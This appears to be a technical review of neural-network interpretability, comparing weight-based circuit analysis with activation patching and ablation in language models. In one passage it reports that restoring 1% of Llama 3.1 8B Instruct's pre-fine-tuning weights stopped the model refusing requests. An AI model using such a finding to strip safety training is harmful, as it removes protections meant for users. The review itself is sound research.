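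In another case, large weights wrongly suggest that a unit tracks position in the text. The unit is active at line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive input weights are from position, but the position information it receives through attention almost exactly cancels that input. Turner and colleagues found that the unit instead depends on attention to code tokens such as "public". Its most effective direct weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace, which keep the unit off at those tokens even when the surrounding text is code. The weight from the line-break token itself is small.

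### How many weights are helpful?

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better, but only among the most effective weights, which are all helpful. Weights of intermediate effectiveness include both kinds, and the least effective weights have almost no influence on the loss. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

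Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, from the least effective up, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage for the same number removed. To estimate how many weights are helpful, they also measured helpfulness in a random sample of 7,765. The number of weights that matter depends heavily on the criterion:

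| Weights counted | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All with a positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Enough to keep the loss within 0.01 nats | 30% | 99 million |
| Enough to keep the loss within 0.1 nats | 15% | 50 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.4% | 8 million |

The highest figure includes many weights whose effect is tiny and may be positive only by chance. Among sampled weights with any effect, about 55% were helpful, which is close to an even split. The lowest figure is probably too optimistic, because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once can do more damage than that total. When Turner and colleagues kept only the most effective 1% of weights, about as many as the model has parameters, the model's predictions became much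 worse.

Even 8 million is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model, so filtering out interference doesn't produce a short description. Turner and colleagues suspect the problem is the choice of units, since listing connections between individual tokens can turn one simple rule into many weights. If 500 tokens can end a word and 500 can begin one, the rule that a new word follows a finished one takes 250,000 weights, but units for whole classes of tokens could express it with one weight.

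### Filtering takes more text than training

An analyst can compute a virtual weight without any data, but needs a great deal of data to decide whether it matters. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on 537 million tokens, over five times as many as they used to train the model, and the helpfulness of sampled weights on a billion. For weights that lead to logits, effectiveness is the product of w², which is known from the weights, and an average that depends only on activity and predictions, which has to be measured on text.

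This removes one of the main advantages of studying weights, that they cover behaviour a given text never triggers. A connection that matters only in rare situations has a low average effect, so a filter would discard it along with the interference. Statistical tests that use only weights don't solve the problem either. Wang's test for attention heads, for example, selects pairs with unusually strong overlap, but a connection can be exceptionally strong and still harmful, as in the case of "utions".

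Interference weights may also be worth studying themselves. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such inputs can activate combinations of features that ordinary text never does, so connections that are harmless in ordinary text could affect the output. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

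Another approach is to learn which weights to keep instead of scoring each one separately. Olah and colleagues suggest training a mask on the virtual weights, with a small penalty for each weight that remains. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) developed a general method for learning masks. At each training step, the method picks at random how many parts of a network to keep, suppresses the rest, and adjusts a ranking of all parts to reduce the damage. This takes joint effects into account. They applied the method to the changes fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that restoring 1% of the model's weights to their earlier values stopped it from refusing requests, without loss of other capabilities. But the ranking depends on the examples and loss function used to train it, so this method also needs data.

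### From one layer to large models

The one-layer study shows that a trained language model can have large virtual weights that only do harm. The example of "IN" and "utions" is especially convincing because it involves only tokens and logits, so unlike the Haiku result, it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right units.

The percentages are less likely to carry over to other models. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and longer training might change the share of harmful weights. In the toy model, longer training made the interference more structured. Larger models have more dimensions, which reduces the overlap between random directions, but they probably also represent many more features. The study can't show which effect is larger. Some of the transcoder's units also respond to several unrelated things, which may make a single weight appear to both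 help and harm.

With a final normalisation, removing one connection would slightly change the divisor s(x) and rescale every other contribution, so the simple formulas for weights leading to logits would no longer be exact. Additional layers cause a larger problem because a connection's effect on the loss then also depends on its indirect paths through later components.

The computation required also rises steeply, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units. Anthropic already trains transcoders with tens of millions of units, and ten million units have about a hundred trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues consider it impractical to measure every connection's effect on the loss, but they expect it to be feasible for small samples. Researchers could use such samples to check how often filters that need less computation keep interference weights or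 discard useful ones in a large model.

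## What do weights leave out that activations show?

Weights contain information about data because training builds them from it. Suppose a matrix W turns an input a into Wa. Let δ be the error signal, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each entry of the output. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then the outer product δaᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δ_i a_j. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this product for every token, so after training

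W = W_0 − η Σ δ_t a_tᵀ,

where W_0 contains the random starting values and t runs over the tokens seen in training. Each term reads a direction that occurred, a_t, and writes along a direction in which the output had an error, δ_t. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the stream vector is a_t. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the stream direction is δ_t.

Training doesn't change how the weights W act on a direction v at right angles to every training input a_t, so Wv = W_0 v, where W_0 is the initial weights. Suppose a neuron's reading vector starts at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and the stream's third coordinate is zero throughout training. The vector might end at (2, −1, 0.3). The 0.3 is left over from initialisation, though it looks like a weak learned sensitivity to the third coordinate.

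Weight decay gradually shrinks leftovers such as the initial weights W_0 toward zero. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) considers training with weight decay once it has converged. The loss gradient then exactly balances the decay, so λW = −Σ δ_t a_tᵀ, where λ is the decay strength. This equation no longer contains W_0. In five-layer image classifiers trained to convergence, a relation derived from this balance generally fitted better than two rival relations. Researchers often stop training language models well before convergence, as Turner and colleagues did with their one-layer model.

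Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so it can change how a matrix reads a direction that never occurred in its inputs. If the input is (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent changes a reading vector along (1, 0.1), but Adam's first step is along (1, 1). That step has a large component along (−0.1, 1), which is at right angles to the input.

### Training aligns reading weights with inputs

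In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson measured which directions training changes. They compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences, making 14 comparisons across seven base models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. For each layer, they took the 50 stream directions along which its inputs vary most and the 50 to which the unembedding responds most strongly. For each set, they divided the share of a matrix's squared change that lies in those directions by the share expected for a randomly oriented change, so a ratio of 1 is the chance level.

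| Matrices | Main input directions | Main prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| W_V and W_in | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| W_O and W_out | 1.28 | 1.10 |

Changes to the query and key matrices favoured the main input directions in every comparison, with ratios from 1.22 to 3.14. Changes to the output matrices hardly favoured the prediction directions. Even a ratio of 2 is a weak preference, because only 2.4% of the squared change then lies in the 50 directions, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

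Experiments on Pythia-410M help explain the asymmetry. For queries and keys, the raw gradient had a ratio of 7.6 to 10.0, depending on the training objective. Randomly re-pairing the error signals with the inputs barely changed this ratio, so the inputs determine the direction. Adam's rescaling then reduced the ratio to between 3.1 and 5.9. The error signals that reached the output matrices were also concentrated in a few directions, but these directions barely overlapped with the prediction directions.

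That overlap was much larger early in pretraining. The ratio for the output matrices themselves rose from 1.00 at step 16 to 2.52 at step 1,000, then fell to 1.30 by step 143,000. In this model, the output matrices were most closely aligned with the prediction directions less than 1% of the way through training.

### Frequency, thresholds and scale

The sum of outer products doesn't show how often each direction occurred. For the same input, one token with an error of 10 changes the weights as much as 1,000 tokens with an error of 0.01 each. A direction present on every token has no effect on the weights if the error is always zero.

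The size of a weight is a poor guide to how often the network uses it. In six of the further-trained models, Ruscio and Thompson found that the 50 main input directions accounted for 43% to 61% of the variation in a layer's inputs. The same directions' share of the change in the query and key weights was 12 to 29 times smaller. They attribute the gap to the Adam optimizer, though they measured its effect only in short training runs.

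Cosines and virtual weights also ignore biases. A bias is a weight, but it doesn't show whether real inputs ever exceed the threshold it sets. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built an extreme case by adding 24 units to each of four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in one task and "he" and "she" in the other. In the simplest version, each new unit computes ReLU(u · x − b), with b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any prompt in the task, so it outputs zero on every one of those prompts.

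If the highest value of u · x across the prompts is 3 and the threshold b is 3.2, the unit is inactive on every prompt and doesn't affect the model's answers. An intervention that raises u · x to 5 would give the unit an activation of 1.8, which could be enough to change the answer. The unit would seem important for the task if judged by its directions alone.

Thresholds also make the input-dependent scale in layer normalisation, s(x), more important. If r · x = 6 and b = −2, a ReLU neuron's input, (r · x)/s(x) + b, is 1 when s(x) is 2 and −0.5 when s(x) is 4, so the neuron is active only in the first case. Another component can therefore switch a neuron off by making the stream vector larger, without writing along the neuron's reading direction. Makelov and colleagues report that s(x) varies little between examples in trained models, so the effect may be small on similar prompts.

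Weights also don't show whether strong connections cancel in practice, as the largest inputs to the line-break unit in Turner and colleagues' model nearly do, or whether different components perform the same function, as the copying heads that Wang froze together do.

### One circuit, from weights and from a prompt

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares connections computed from weights with connections traced on a real prompt. Its main example is a transcoder unit in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on forms of the word "all". For the prompt "The team completed all", a tracing tool calculated how much each token and each earlier unit contributed to the unit's activation.

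| Connection | According to the weights | Contribution on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "all" to the layer 20 unit | not among the top tokens | 8.91 |
| Layer 18 unit to the layer 20 unit | strong | 8.03 |
| "all" to the layer 18 unit | strong | 60.67 |
| Layer 0 unit to the layer 18 unit | strong | 8.39 |

In the weights, the tokens most strongly connected to the layer 20 unit are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. The tokens most strongly connected to the layer 18 unit are "All", "all" and "ALL", which describe it correctly. An analyst using only weights would therefore misread the layer 20 unit from its own token list, but could interpret it correctly by following its strong connection back to the layer 18 unit.

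Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated this. For each unit, their method selects the tokens and earlier units with unusually strong connections to it, and adds the tokens already found for those earlier units. It then runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps the ones that activate the unit. The method needs no body of text, but this last step requires running the model.

In GPT-2 small, 58.8% of units had at least one token that passed the check, compared with 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures measure how many units can be described with single tokens, not how many strong connections the models use. In Gemma and Llama, units that could be described this way were least common in the middle layers, where many units depend on context.

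In Gemma, the descriptions based on weights generally predicted text that would activate the unit as well as or better than descriptions based on activations did. They were worse at covering everything the unit responds to. Where the weight-based method found no description, the activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor.

The check can also reject a meaningful connection. One unit in layer 3 is active on Python code that draws charts, and an earlier unit for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. Neither word activates the chart unit on its own. The connection may matter only in code, or it may not matter at all, and we can't tell which from the weights.

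Activations alone can be equally misleading. A unit in layer 21 of Gemma is active on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests little about what it does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced its effect on the words that followed and found that it mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

### An intervention can activate an unused path

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. Patching can also target a single direction v. If h is the current activation vector, h′ the one from the other input, and v has length 1, the patched vector is

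h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Normally, only the third unit carries the signal. The output weights ignore the first unit, and the second is always zero. The table shows what happens when we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1:

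| | Output weight | Value for x = 1 | Value for x = 5 | Value after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5. It takes the difference between the inputs from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and uses it to activate unit 2, which no normal input activates. The weights allow this path, but the network doesn't use it on normal inputs, so the patched direction only appears to carry the input.

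Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the recipient task. They optimised a direction in the layer 8 MLP's activations to make the model prefer the repeated name. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. After they deleted the part of the direction in the null space of W_out, which can't affect the MLP's output, patching removed only 13.5%. Replacing all of the MLP's activations increased the preference by 8%.

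Researchers found a more effective direction to patch after replacing an MLP's trained weights with random ones, so a successful patch doesn't show that training gave the MLP a role in the task.

Makelov and colleagues found that a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same kind of test. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% after they deleted the part that the three name-copying heads can't read. They therefore recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

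The effect occurs with facts as well as names. In GPT-2 XL, patching activations along certain directions in MLP layers changed which fact the model recalled, but patching the layers' entire activations had almost no effect. Patching along one of these directions corresponds to a small permanent edit of W_out, which helps explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing layers that didn't seem to store it.

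### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so even a correct direction will usually have a part in the null space. They conclude that a large null-space part is no reason for suspicion.

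To show that the test can reject a correct direction, they apply it to unit 3 of the toy network. The output weights can read only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of its direction (0, 0, 1). Using this part as it stands gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, this part has a length of only 0.45. When it is scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is exactly 5. (Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the result worse.)

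The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same steps, because the toy network has only one readable direction. The test therefore can't tell the two apart in this network. In GPT-2 small, W_out has 768 readable directions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

Wu and colleagues also object that the misleading patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so a single one that removes nearly half of the preference is significant. Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment on facts as well, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

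The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 small represents the information. In their search, Wu and colleagues could change the answer in 70% of cases by patching the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4% by patching that layer's MLP. The groups disagree about what to conclude when a patch works. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

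### How common are misleading interventions?

Patching can easily create vectors that a model would never produce. Suppose all normal vectors lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with three common intervention methods. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead if it activates a path that the model doesn't normally use.

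Liu and Chen could count the misleading cases because switching off the silent units they had planted showed whether a patch depended on them. They used an optimiser to find directions that would change the answer. In the "he" or "she" task, the planted units supplied more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful patches, depending on the model and the type of unit. These figures exclude a fourth type of unit, designed to keep every neuron within its normal range, which the optimiser used much less often.

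The share was lower for "is" or "are", at 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 small and 17% to 76% in the larger models. Measuring the distance between patched vectors and normal ones didn't reveal the problem. In the pronoun task, the misleading patches were closer to normal vectors than the genuine patches were.

These figures show what an optimiser does when a shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often real models have one. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. Checking for such neurons detected 80% to 94% of misleading patches when the planted units pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual. Standard interventions may therefore be mostly sound, but this check would miss almost all problems caused by unusual combinations.

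Results based on activations also depend on the text used. In Mistral-7B, the preference of query and key changes for the main input directions ranged from 2.22 on Wikipedia articles to 3.26 on conversations with an assistant. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the texts that most strongly activated a neuron suggested different meanings in different datasets. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that connections weighted by how often two units are active together often differ greatly from the original virtual weights and depend on the text used to compute them.

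### Propose from weights, check on activations, confirm by ablation

Weights and activations fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use them in sequence. Weights are the best place to start because they can reveal paths that a particular text never activates. For example, a study of activations on Liu and Chen's prompts would find nothing unusual about the planted units. A strong connection found this way is still only a candidate, since it may be an interference weight or belong to a unit that is never active.

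The next step is to run the model normally on several kinds of text. This shows whether the source is active, whether its contribution brings the target over its threshold, and whether other contributions cancel it. A candidate that stays inactive on these texts may still matter, because other inputs might activate it.

Even a component that is active at the right moments may not cause the behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, among transformers trained on sequences of brackets, those with a certain attention pattern were more likely to apply the rule for nested brackets to new data. But preventing models from using the pattern could make them follow the rule more often, so in these cases the pattern worked against the behaviour it helped predict.

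Confirming a proposed connection therefore requires ablation, with precautions against the failures described above. Replacing a component's output with its average or with a value from another real input reduces the risk of activating an unused path, though patching can still activate one. Liu and Chen also suggest keeping later neurons within their normal range and checking whether the effect remains. As in Wang's experiments, it also helps to remove components in groups and compare the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size.

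For the two "all" units in Gemma, the weights and one traced prompt are consistent. The remaining test is to remove the connection between the two units and check whether the layer 20 unit becomes less active in other sentences containing "all".
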